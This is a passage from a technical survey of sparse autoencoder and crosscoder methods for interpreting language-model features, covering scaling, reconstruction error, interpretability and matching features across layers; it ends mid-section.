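Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute in proportion to the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton's team thinks it has quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than this one layer contains. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude, and say the field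 must find more efficient algorithms.

### GPT-4 and the effect of model size

A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI reported similar work on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, a point late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

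Their main change was to replace the encoder's ReLU and the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four features have strengths 5, 4, 0.3 and 0.2, a ReLU keeps all of them, but TopK with $k=2$ keeps only the 5 and the 4. Removing the L1 penalty stops it from making features activate too weakly, and TopK lets researchers choose L0 directly. TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same L0, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

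The team also nearly solved the problem of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died. To prevent this, the team set each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction at the start of training, so that every feature began by detecting the direction it wrote. They also added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In the dictionary of 16 million features, only 7% were dead, which left more live features than Anthropic had in a dictionary twice the size. So the training procedure, rather than a shortage of concepts, probably explains why 65% of the features in the Claude dictionary were dead.

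Gao's team fitted a formula for the share of variance that a fully trained SAE leaves unexplained, given $n$ features of which $k$ are active. With two values of $k$ filled in, the formula for GPT-4 becomes

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20, \qquad L(n,128) \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.18$$

With 32 active features, enlarging the dictionary from 131,000 features to 16.8 million reduces the unexplained share from 0.42 to 0.30. With 128 active features, the same enlargement reduces it from 0.34 to 0.23. Halving the first term in each formula takes about 71 times as many features for $k=32$ and 23 times as many for $k=128$. The second term stays constant however large the dictionary, which sets a floor on the unexplained share. The team did not expect such a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure,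 or noise that no dictionary can compress. The exact height of the floor is an extrapolation.

To measure the effect of model size, they trained SAEs on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. At $k=32$, a larger model needed more features to reach the same error, and its error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This discouraging result is the most direct answer to the 2023 question about cost. It may overstate the problem, because a larger model might represent more concepts at once and so be at a disadvantage when limited to 32 active features.

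The number of tokens needed for full training grew only as about $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, so compute would grow as about $n^{1.65}$ rather than $n^2$. But Gao and colleagues point out that such slow growth in tokens can't continue forever, because each feature would have fewer and fewer examples to learn from.

They also tested how well GPT-4 performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its residual stream. By the measure used in 2023, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. By a measure the team prefers, the altered GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 98.2% figure makes the SAE look better than it is because the baseline, a network with its residual stream set to zero, is even weaker than the one in the 2023 experiment.

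### Dictionaries for whole models

The work on Claude and GPT-4 left open whether SAEs train well at other depths and in other parts of the network. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), and on three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the 2B and 9B models has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity.

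These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Like TopK, it avoids the weakening caused by the L1 penalty, but it lets the number of active features vary, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one. Activations differed in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the team first rescaled them to a common size. They could then use the same learning rate everywhere and vary mainly the sparsity penalty. The success of this one recipe across so many layers and sites is good evidence that training transfers.

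In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) covered all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Their 256 dictionaries include two sizes for each of the same three sites, plus transcoders. In tests on the residual stream, TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstructions. The team, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, also reduced the resources needed by computing activations when needed instead of storing them, so an SAE for this model can train on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. Lieberum's team had stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations.

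DeepMind then extended its approach to Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team trained SAEs on every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and included some dictionaries that span several layers. They used Matryoshka training, which orders the features and requires the earliest ones to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. This encourages the SAE to keep broad features at the front of a large dictionary instead of replacing them with narrower ones. The paper lists as an open question whether this resolves feature splitting.

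In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained 544 SAEs on seven models, some of which are not ordinary transformers. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream. Almost all of them had a negligible number of dead features by the end of training. The team excluded extremely large activations, most of which occurred on the first token of an input, so the SAEs did not learn to describe them. The paper's account of training gives no reconstruction errors.

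| Source | Models and layers | Sites | Features per SAE | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Residual stream | 1M, 4M, 34M | Under 300 | Similar to Claude's pretraining data |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one late layer | Residual stream | Up to 16M | Chosen in advance, e.g. 32 | 40 billion tokens for the largest SAE |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream (27B: residual stream only) | 16K to 1M | Several values per site | 4 to 16 billion tokens like Gemma 1's pretraining data |
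| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 32K, 128K | 50 | SlimPajama, a public collection |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, all layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | 10 to 150 | Like Gemma 3's pretraining data; chats for the chat models |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | Alibaba's own pretraining data |

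### The size of a full suite

Even modest dictionaries add up when every layer has one. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, and its SAEs have 65,536 features, an expansion factor of 16. Counting encoder and decoder weights as before, the total is

$$36 \times 2 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \approx 19.3\text{ billion}$$

parameters, more than twice as many as in the model itself. This covers one site and one level of sparsity. *Qwen-Scope* provides two levels, which doubles the total to almost 39 billion. A dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude, would have 275 billion parameters at this width, and one for each of the 36 layers would bring the total to 9.9 trillion.

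Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 to train sparse autoencoders on much smaller models. Their suite has more than 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The largest single dictionary for Claude has more features than the whole suite.

Covering every layer therefore meant using small dictionaries. These suites show that SAEs can be trained at every layer, but these SAEs probably miss most of the rarer concepts. If the frequency rule from Claude holds for other models, a dictionary of 65,536 features will lack features for most concepts that occur less than about once in 65,000 tokens.

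### Errors by depth and site

Researchers commonly compare layers by the share of variance that the SAE's reconstruction leaves unexplained. Another common measure is the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders performed consistently at layers spread evenly through the 2B and 9B models, with only smooth changes with depth. Depth is probably not what caused the dead features that Cunningham's team found in Pythia's MLP layers, since newer methods work on MLP layers in much deeper networks. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemma Scope decomposes the MLP's output rather than the values of its neurons.

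The site made more difference. SAEs left about the same share of variance unexplained in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but splicing in a residual-stream SAE raised the loss more. McDougall and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 3. Lieberum's team suggests the reason is that each attention or MLP output is only a small part of the residual stream. Suppose the stream typically varies by 10 and one MLP output by 2. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, its typical error is 4.5 in the stream but only 0.9 in the MLP output. Later layers read from the stream, so they receive an error five times as large when the SAE replaces the stream.

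He and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B, where residual-stream SAEs generally did best on both measures. They suspect that cross-layer superposition is the cause, because training on fragments of features may add noise. Part of the result may also come from their formula for explained variance, which divides the error by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance around the average. If an activation has a squared length of 10 and half of that is constant, an error of 2 counts as 80% explained by their formula and 60% by the usual one. An SAE can reproduce the constant part with its offset, without any features. But the choice of formula would not affect the loss after splicing, so the difference between the Llama and Gemma results remains unexplained.

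Splicing in the larger SAE at layer 15 of Llama increased the loss by 0.162, or an 18% rise in perplexity. In Cunningham's experiment on Pythia-70M, perplexity rose by 60%. The improvement is large, although the models and layers differ too much for a precise comparison. An 18% rise is still a sizeable error for one layer.

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position and the kind of text. In Gemma 2, the error was close to zero on the first token and rose quickly over the next few. It then kept rising more slowly for attention and the residual stream, while for the MLP it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Of the kinds of text Lieberum's team tried, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because they were trained mostly on English text. For SAEs that He's team trained on passages of 1,024 tokens,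 the error was 12% higher towards the end of passages of 8,192 tokens.

Chat training, in contrast, made little difference. SAEs trained on the original Gemma 2 9B raised the loss of its chat version only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version. In Llama, the SAEs carried over to the chat version at every layer except the last. Researchers may therefore not need to train a new suite for every version of a model.

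### Whether people can read the features

In Claude 3 Sonnet, as in the one-layer model, features were easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activity of each on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average, and a manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons gave the same result. The features were also not just copies of neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity.

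Some of the features are much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it seems to represent errors in code generally. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on descriptions in several languages and on photographs, although the SAE never trained on images. These features are selected examples, and their meaning is clearest when they fire strongly. The bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

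Typical features are less clear. On Llama, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 random features from three layers and also checked some by hand. They found no pattern in about 10%. They looked only at the 20 passages on which each feature fired most strongly, so the real proportion may be higher. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones and found that a large fraction of their own features did not yet stand for one clear thing, especially in GPT-4.

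They also warn that automated scores can be too high. In earlier work at OpenAI, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it fires on every "stop" still scored high, even though it also covers many cases where the feature does not fire. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific, so high scores for a very large dictionary deserve extra caution.

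Engineering progress since 2023 has made SAEs more accurate and more practical to train, but there is little sign that it has made individual features easier to understand. Human raters judged features from attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and saw little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and one other design. He and colleagues found no significant difference between TopK and the older ReLU design, although TopK reconstructed equally well with a third as many active features. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores.

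### What low reconstruction error cannot show

A better balance of reconstruction accuracy and sparsity does not always make a dictionary better. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but it would explain nothing, because each feature would only identify a single activation.

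A milder version of the problem affects comparisons between real dictionaries. The choice of 32 active features can encode about 426 bits of information in a dictionary of 131,000 features and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The larger dictionary can describe an activation more precisely even if its features are no more meaningful, so we should expect size alone to reduce error somewhat.

Templeton's team tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh-based penalty, which levels off for strong activations. This improved their standard measures but made the features less interpretable, and they don't know why.

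Average error also barely changes when an SAE misses rare concepts. If a concept occurs on one token in a million, leaving it out adds only about a millionth to the unexplained share of variance. An SAE could lack thousands of such concepts and still have nearly the same error. The team noticed the missing London boroughs only because it looked for them by name.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried measures closer to what researchers want from features. They collected 61 yes-or-no questions about texts, on subjects such as sentiment and language, and tested how well the best single feature predicted the answer to each. They also removed features one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread across the model's possible next words. In GPT-2 small, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of the residual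 stream. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests, as did SAEs with more active features, until the number of active features came close to the width of the residual stream. But more active features also made each feature harder to explain by simple word patterns, so the best L0 depends on which of these properties a researcher cares about.

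## Comparing the features found at different layers

Researchers usually train each layer's SAE separately, from its own random starting weights, so a feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. In GPT-2 small, for example, a feature for panic is number 21,891 in the first layer's dictionary, 19,235 in the second's and 20,272 in the third's. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) followed this feature through six layers, and each version's activity had a correlation of at least 0.96 with that of the next. Researchers have to work out which features correspond before they can say how a concept develops through a network or how many different features a suite of SAEs contains.

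### Three ways to match features

The method that takes the least compute matches each feature in one layer to the feature in the next layer whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. It needs only the SAEs' weights, and several features can be matched to the same one.

Another method runs the network on a large text sample and matches each feature with the feature in the other layer whose activation strengths correlate best with its own. This compares how the features behave, but it takes much more computation, and rare features may fire together too few times for a reliable correlation.

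The last method pairs all the features at once, using each exactly once, to minimise the total squared difference between paired features' weights. When the weight vectors have length 1, the squared difference is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so this is the same as maximising the total cosine similarity.

The methods can disagree even in a tiny case. Say that layer 10 has a feature for Spain with direction (1, 0) and one for Portugal with direction (0.8, 0.6). Layer 11 has feature P with direction (0.96, 0.28) and feature Q with direction (0, 1). On four tokens, they have these strengths:

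| Feature | "Madrid" | "Lisbon" | "Portugal" | "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, Spain | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 10, Portugal | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 11, P | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 11, Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The Spain and Portugal features from layer 10 both match P by cosine similarity, at 0.96 and 0.94. The one-to-one assignment must also use Q, so it pairs Spain with P and Portugal with Q, although the similarity of Portugal and Q is only 0.6. Correlation gives the same pairs but ranks them in the opposite order, because Portugal and Q correlate perfectly and Spain and P correlate at only 0.52.

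None of these answers is quite right, because P is a feature for Iberia in general. The network's activation on "Portugal" hardly changes direction between the layers, going from (3.2, 2.4) at layer 10 to (3.84, 3.12) at layer 11, but the two SAEs divide it up differently. So a feature without a good match doesn't prove that the network has dropped a concept. Even SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds learn partly different features, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

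### How long features last

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, applied the one-to-one assignment to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 features for each layer's residual stream. Their method, SAE Match, corrects for scale because activations in the residual stream get larger with depth while the SAEs' directions all have length 1. The JumpReLU thresholds grow with the activations, so the team multiplied each direction by its feature's threshold before matching, which improved the matches.

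They had a language model compare written descriptions of the matched features. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. After that, the share rose, and features followed from layers 10, 12 and 20 kept a similar meaning for about five layers. The poor matches in early layers may be partly an artefact of uneven sparsity. Among the dictionaries for the first five layers, one had an L0 of 59 and another had 141, and the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better when the team chose dictionaries with more even L0.

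They also tried using the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, replaced each feature with its match, decoded with the next layer's dictionary and passed the result to the rest of the network. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring activations are similar and provides little evidence about whether the individual matches are correct.

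In follow-up work on the same model, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied where each feature comes from. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* compares the feature's direction with those in three dictionaries: for the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The paper classes a feature as passed on if only the earlier stream has a close match, and as newly formed if only the attention or MLP output has one. A match in both the stream and an output suggests that the layer processed an existing feature. Some features have no close match in any of the three dictionaries.

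To see how common these cases are, the team checked which of a feature's matches were active when the feature was. Results were unsettled in layers 0 to 5, where many features had no active match. The mix was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 15, a growing share of features came from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone, so the last layers seem to form fewer new features.

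This method works backwards from each feature, so it can't detect features that a layer removes. Balcells and colleagues compared adjacent layers in both directions in GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 24,576 features per layer. They counted a feature as passed through if, over 10 million tokens, its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature in the next layer. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers.

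This looks like the opposite of what happens in Gemma, where later layers mostly pass features on. The studies used different criteria as well as different models. Balcells and colleagues used a very strict cutoff of 0.95, which a feature that splits in two will usually miss, whereas Laptev and colleagues only required the best match to be active. In the Iberia example, Spain would count as disappearing by the strict criterion and as passed on by the loose one. I would not rely much on any single figure for how many features persist.

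Some features that seem to disappear probably split or merge. Balcells and colleagues looked for these features in the part of the next layer's activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They also found features that behave like logic gates. For example, one layer 2 feature fires on mentions of Estonia, and when it does, two layer 1 features are almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

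### One dictionary for several layers

Another approach uses the same dictionary at every layer, so features don't need to be matched. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They did this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and three other models. Since the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

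On a single token, most features were active at only one layer, but over 10 million tokens, the same features were active at many layers. For example, if a feature fires equally strongly at layer 3 on one token and at layer 5 on another, the variance of its layer number is 0 on each token but 1 over both. In the Pythia models, the average variance for one feature over many tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. A value of 100% would mean that features had no preference for particular layers. The spread on single tokens accounted for only about 1% to 10% of a feature's variance.

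In larger models, features were generally active over a wider range of layers. This fits the team's finding that activations at neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models, perhaps because each layer changes the residual stream less.

Lawson and colleagues attribute the small number of layers at which a feature is active on a single token to drift, a change in the representation's direction from layer to layer. Separate SAEs can follow the drift by learning a slightly different direction at each layer, but a feature shared across layers has one fixed direction. This may be why Balagansky's features last for about five layers and Lawson's often for one. Translating all layers into the coordinates of the last layer with trained linear maps made features last only modestly longer on single tokens.

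The growth of the residual stream may also contribute. The SAE rescaled every activation to a standard size and kept only the 32 strongest features. If a layer writes a concept with length 2 into a stream of length 10, the concept is a fifth as long as the stream. If the stream then grows to length 40 while the concept stays the same, the concept is only a twentieth as long, and its feature may drop out of the top 32 and switch off even though the stream still contains the concept.

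The shared SAE reconstructed the Pythia models' activations about as well as separate SAEs did, but neither was very accurate with only 32 active features. Replacing the residual stream with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity by 50% to 76% in the Pythia models and more than quadrupled it in Gemma 2 2B. The method also saves no compute, since the SAE has to process every layer's activation for every token.

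In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) shared dictionaries between layers to save compute. They measured the angles between the activations of different layers, grouped similar layers and trained one SAE per group. Each SAE processed a billion tokens, taking the activation from a randomly chosen layer in its group, so training it took no more compute than training an SAE for a single layer. They chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle within a group was, on average, below 36 degrees. They left out the last layer because it was too different from the others to share a dictionary.

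| Model | Separate SAEs | Shared SAEs | Compute saved | Variance unexplained | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 42.5% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 53.3% | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 53.7% | 18.2% | 6.4% |

Sharing SAEs left about 1.5 percentage points more variance unexplained than training separate ones, and raised the model's loss by about 0.6 points more. These are fairly small declines for half the compute. Ghilardi and colleagues could instead have used the same compute to train a smaller SAE for every layer, but those SAEs raised the loss by 7.1% to 8.1%. How the layers were grouped mattered less. Dividing them into equal groups worked nearly as well as grouping them by angle, and for Pythia-160M it raised the loss less.

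Automated interpretability scores, based on 64 features per SAE, barely changed. But all these measures are averages, so they would hardly show the loss of rare features that only one layer in a group needs. Sharing also has a limit, since using one SAE for all the layers gave the worst reconstructions.

### Training features to predict the next layer's features

The methods so far either match features after training or make layers share them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead gives each layer its own dictionary and trains the dictionaries to correspond. An encoder turns the residual stream before a layer into 32 active features, and a decoder uses these to predict the stream after the layer. The next layer's encoder then turns the prediction into features. Training minimises the difference between these features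 and those the same encoder computes from the real activation. The method starts at the last layer, where the target is the model's own output, and works back to the first.

The team tested this on eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They measured the strength of the direct connection between every pair of features in adjacent layers by multiplying one layer's decoder weights by the next layer's encoder weights. On average, a feature's five strongest connections made up 54% of its total connection strength, compared with 22% for ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2 Large, they followed a feature for praise, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

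The new method was trained directly for this kind of correspondence, so high scores are expected. Comparing it with a control that used the unchanged residual stream as the prediction is more informative. The researchers measured how much of the variation in one layer's feature scores (before the encoder selects the top 32) a linear formula could predict from the previous layer. The control gave 32%, and the new method gave 59%. Ordinary SAEs averaged 31%, so their correspondence between layers may arise almost entirely because the stream changes slowly.

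Kaneko and colleagues also had one language model describe 50 features and their strongest successors, and another judge whether each pair represented the same concept. It judged that 72% of pairs did, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The method also makes features easy to predict from one layer to the next, so it might favour concepts that persist across layers over those that a layer computes for the first time.

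### Copied forward or computed again

When a feature in one layer matches a feature in the next, the residual stream may have carried it forward, or the later layer may have computed it again independently. Only the second case is a sign of cross-layer superposition.

Correlation doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, a feature with strength 4 after layer 5 on some token might also be active after layer 6 for any of the three reasons below. Two interventions together distinguish them. One subtracts everything layer 6 added to the residual stream, and the other removes the feature after layer 5 and reruns layer 6.

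| What layer 6 does | Strength after layer 6 | After subtracting layer 6's output | After removing the feature at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature alone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Detects the feature and strengthens it | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Computes the concept again from other information | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If the strengths keep these proportions on every token, the correlation between the two layers is 1 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Cosine similarity can't either, because the direction is the same.

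Laptev and colleagues tried a version of the second intervention at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature's closest match from the activation and checked whether the feature switched off. It did so much more often than when they removed a random one of the five closest matches, so similarity between directions is some evidence of a causal link. But a feature that switches off could belong in either of the first two rows. The effect was smaller when the feature had other active matches, for instance in the MLP output, which is consistent with a feature having several sources.

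Removal can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a layer normally computes a concept again when it doesn't. Language models sometimes repair themselves after damage, as Laptev's team points out, so a feature might survive only because the layer computed the concept in response to the deletion.

Some evidence suggests that features can be copied over several layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B that strongly affects the model's behaviour. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at earlier layers had a similarly strong effect, so the layers in between did not erase it. This doesn't show that the network normally writes the feature that early, and the feature's closest matches in other layers became less similar with distance from layer 28.

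Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed causal test, in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They studied combinations of three features in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and one in the residual stream after layer 8. To find candidates, they subtracted the MLP's output and measured how much the last feature changed. They then removed only the MLP feature. In 38,125 of about 263,000 combinations, this changed the last feature by at least two standard deviations.

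A cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 missed 88% of those strong cases, because neither earlier feature was that similar to the feature they led to. A cutoff of 0.4 still missed 62%. In Gemma 3 4B, the team tested only the 30,000 most promising combinations between two layers, and a cutoff of 0.7 missed 54% of the strong cases. Matching by direction therefore finds features that persist but misses much of how layers build new features from old ones.

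Droste and colleagues also removed features from the stream before the MLP. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, this changed the matching MLP feature by at least two standard deviations 92% of the time. MLPs evidently respond to features already in the stream, as in the second row of the table. However, the team selected these pairs for their strong connection, and the two features in a pair may not represent the same concept. It is still unknown how often a layer independently recomputes a concept, as in the third row. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers, make matching unnecessary, but a crosscoder feature active at two layers could still be an example of any of the three cases in the table.

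## Dictionaries trained on many layers at once

A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers and reconstructs all of them from a single set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, partly to deal with cross-layer superposition. They argue that two neighbouring layers of a transformer work almost in parallel, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. If a network has more layers than a computation has steps, it can easily split one step between two layers.

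Separate dictionaries are also wasteful when the stream carries a feature forward. In one of the paper's examples, two features are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into a new feature that is present at the last three. SAEs for the five layers would learn 13 features, five copies of each original one and three of the new one, while an ideal crosscoder would learn three. Most of the connections between the 13 SAE features would only reflect that a feature persists.

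### How a crosscoder works

Let $\mathbf{x}^l$ be the activation at layer $l$. The crosscoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^l\,\mathbf{x}^l + \mathbf{b}_e\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^l = W_d^l\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d^l$$

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but the feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$ are the same for all layers. A feature can therefore point in a different direction at each layer, which was impossible in the shared SAE of Lawson and colleagues. What makes it one feature is that it fires on the same tokens. Training minimises

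$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|\mathbf{x}^l-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\|\mathbf{w}_i^l\|_2$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i^l$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes at layer $l$. These directions can have any length, and a longer one means that the feature is more strongly present at that layer. The penalty grows with the sum of the lengths.

Another option would be to join a feature's decoder vectors from all layers into one long vector and penalise its length. If the vectors have length 3 at one layer and 4 at another, the sum of the lengths is 7 but the joint length is 5. For equal lengths at $N$ layers, the sum grows as $N$ and the joint length as $\sqrt{N}$, so using the joint length penalises features less for spreading over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and suits the search for layer-specific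 features. They add that the joint length gives a better balance between error and sparsity over the whole model.

The choice of penalty affects concepts that the network splits between layers. In the earlier sarcasm example, separate SAEs with a heavy L1 penalty shrink layer 5's 0.6 to 0.1 and layer 6's 0.4 to 0. A crosscoder with the summed penalty gives the same values, while one with the joint penalty would keep about 0.18 and 0.12. The summed version saves dictionary space by storing a concept once, but it preserves weak fragments no better than separate SAEs do.

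The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that a feature's strength can depend on every layer. Its description of layer 3 might use information that the network computes only at layer 15, which makes it awkward for tracing causes. Other versions restrict what a feature can read and write:

| Model | Each feature reads | Each feature helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | One layer | The same layer |
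| Acausal crosscoder | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder (cross-layer transcoder) | The residual stream before one MLP layer | The outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones |

### Comparing crosscoders with separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. But a crosscoder takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs that each have as many features as it does, and with the same compute, the SAEs had a lower loss. With large amounts of compute, the crosscoder needed about twice as much to match them.

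The crosscoder looked far better than the SAEs when the team measured reconstruction error against the number of features active in the whole model. But this measure counts a feature that persists through all 18 layers once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs, which almost guarantees the crosscoder a large advantage. The team acknowledges that grouping similar SAE features after training might in theory achieve the same thing, although the randomness of SAE training would make this difficult.

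Attempts to reduce the compute that crosscoders need had limited success. The team restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping that a moderate window would give most of the benefit, but the loss changed steadily as the window grew. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that used the same compute. Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to reach the same loss. They were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal crosscoders but slightly less so than SAEs.

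The team plotted the decoder lengths of 50 random features across layers. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, sometimes suddenly but more often gradually, and many had a substantial length at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted a lot, even between layers where the feature stayed strong.

A smaller experiment suggests that the drift comes from MLP layers. The team trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream before a single MLP layer and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the output, and those in both. The shared features often had quite different directions in the stream and the output, so MLP layers seem to pass many features on in a new direction. The output-only features show some of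 what the layer newly computes. One fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind.

Cross-layer superposition should make features grow gradually over several layers. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce a feature by itself and the next could amplify it, so the plots are consistent with both explanations. They also did not test interpretability systematically, and report only an impression that crosscoder features are about as easy to understand as SAE features.

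### Features that write to eight layers but read from two

A feature's decoder lengths show which layers it writes to, but they can mislead about which layers its information comes from. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using two ratios. Norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder lengths divided by the largest one. Functional coherence is the same ratio, but with each layer's decoder length replaced by the relative change in the feature's strength when that layer's activation alone is set to zero in the crosscoder's input.

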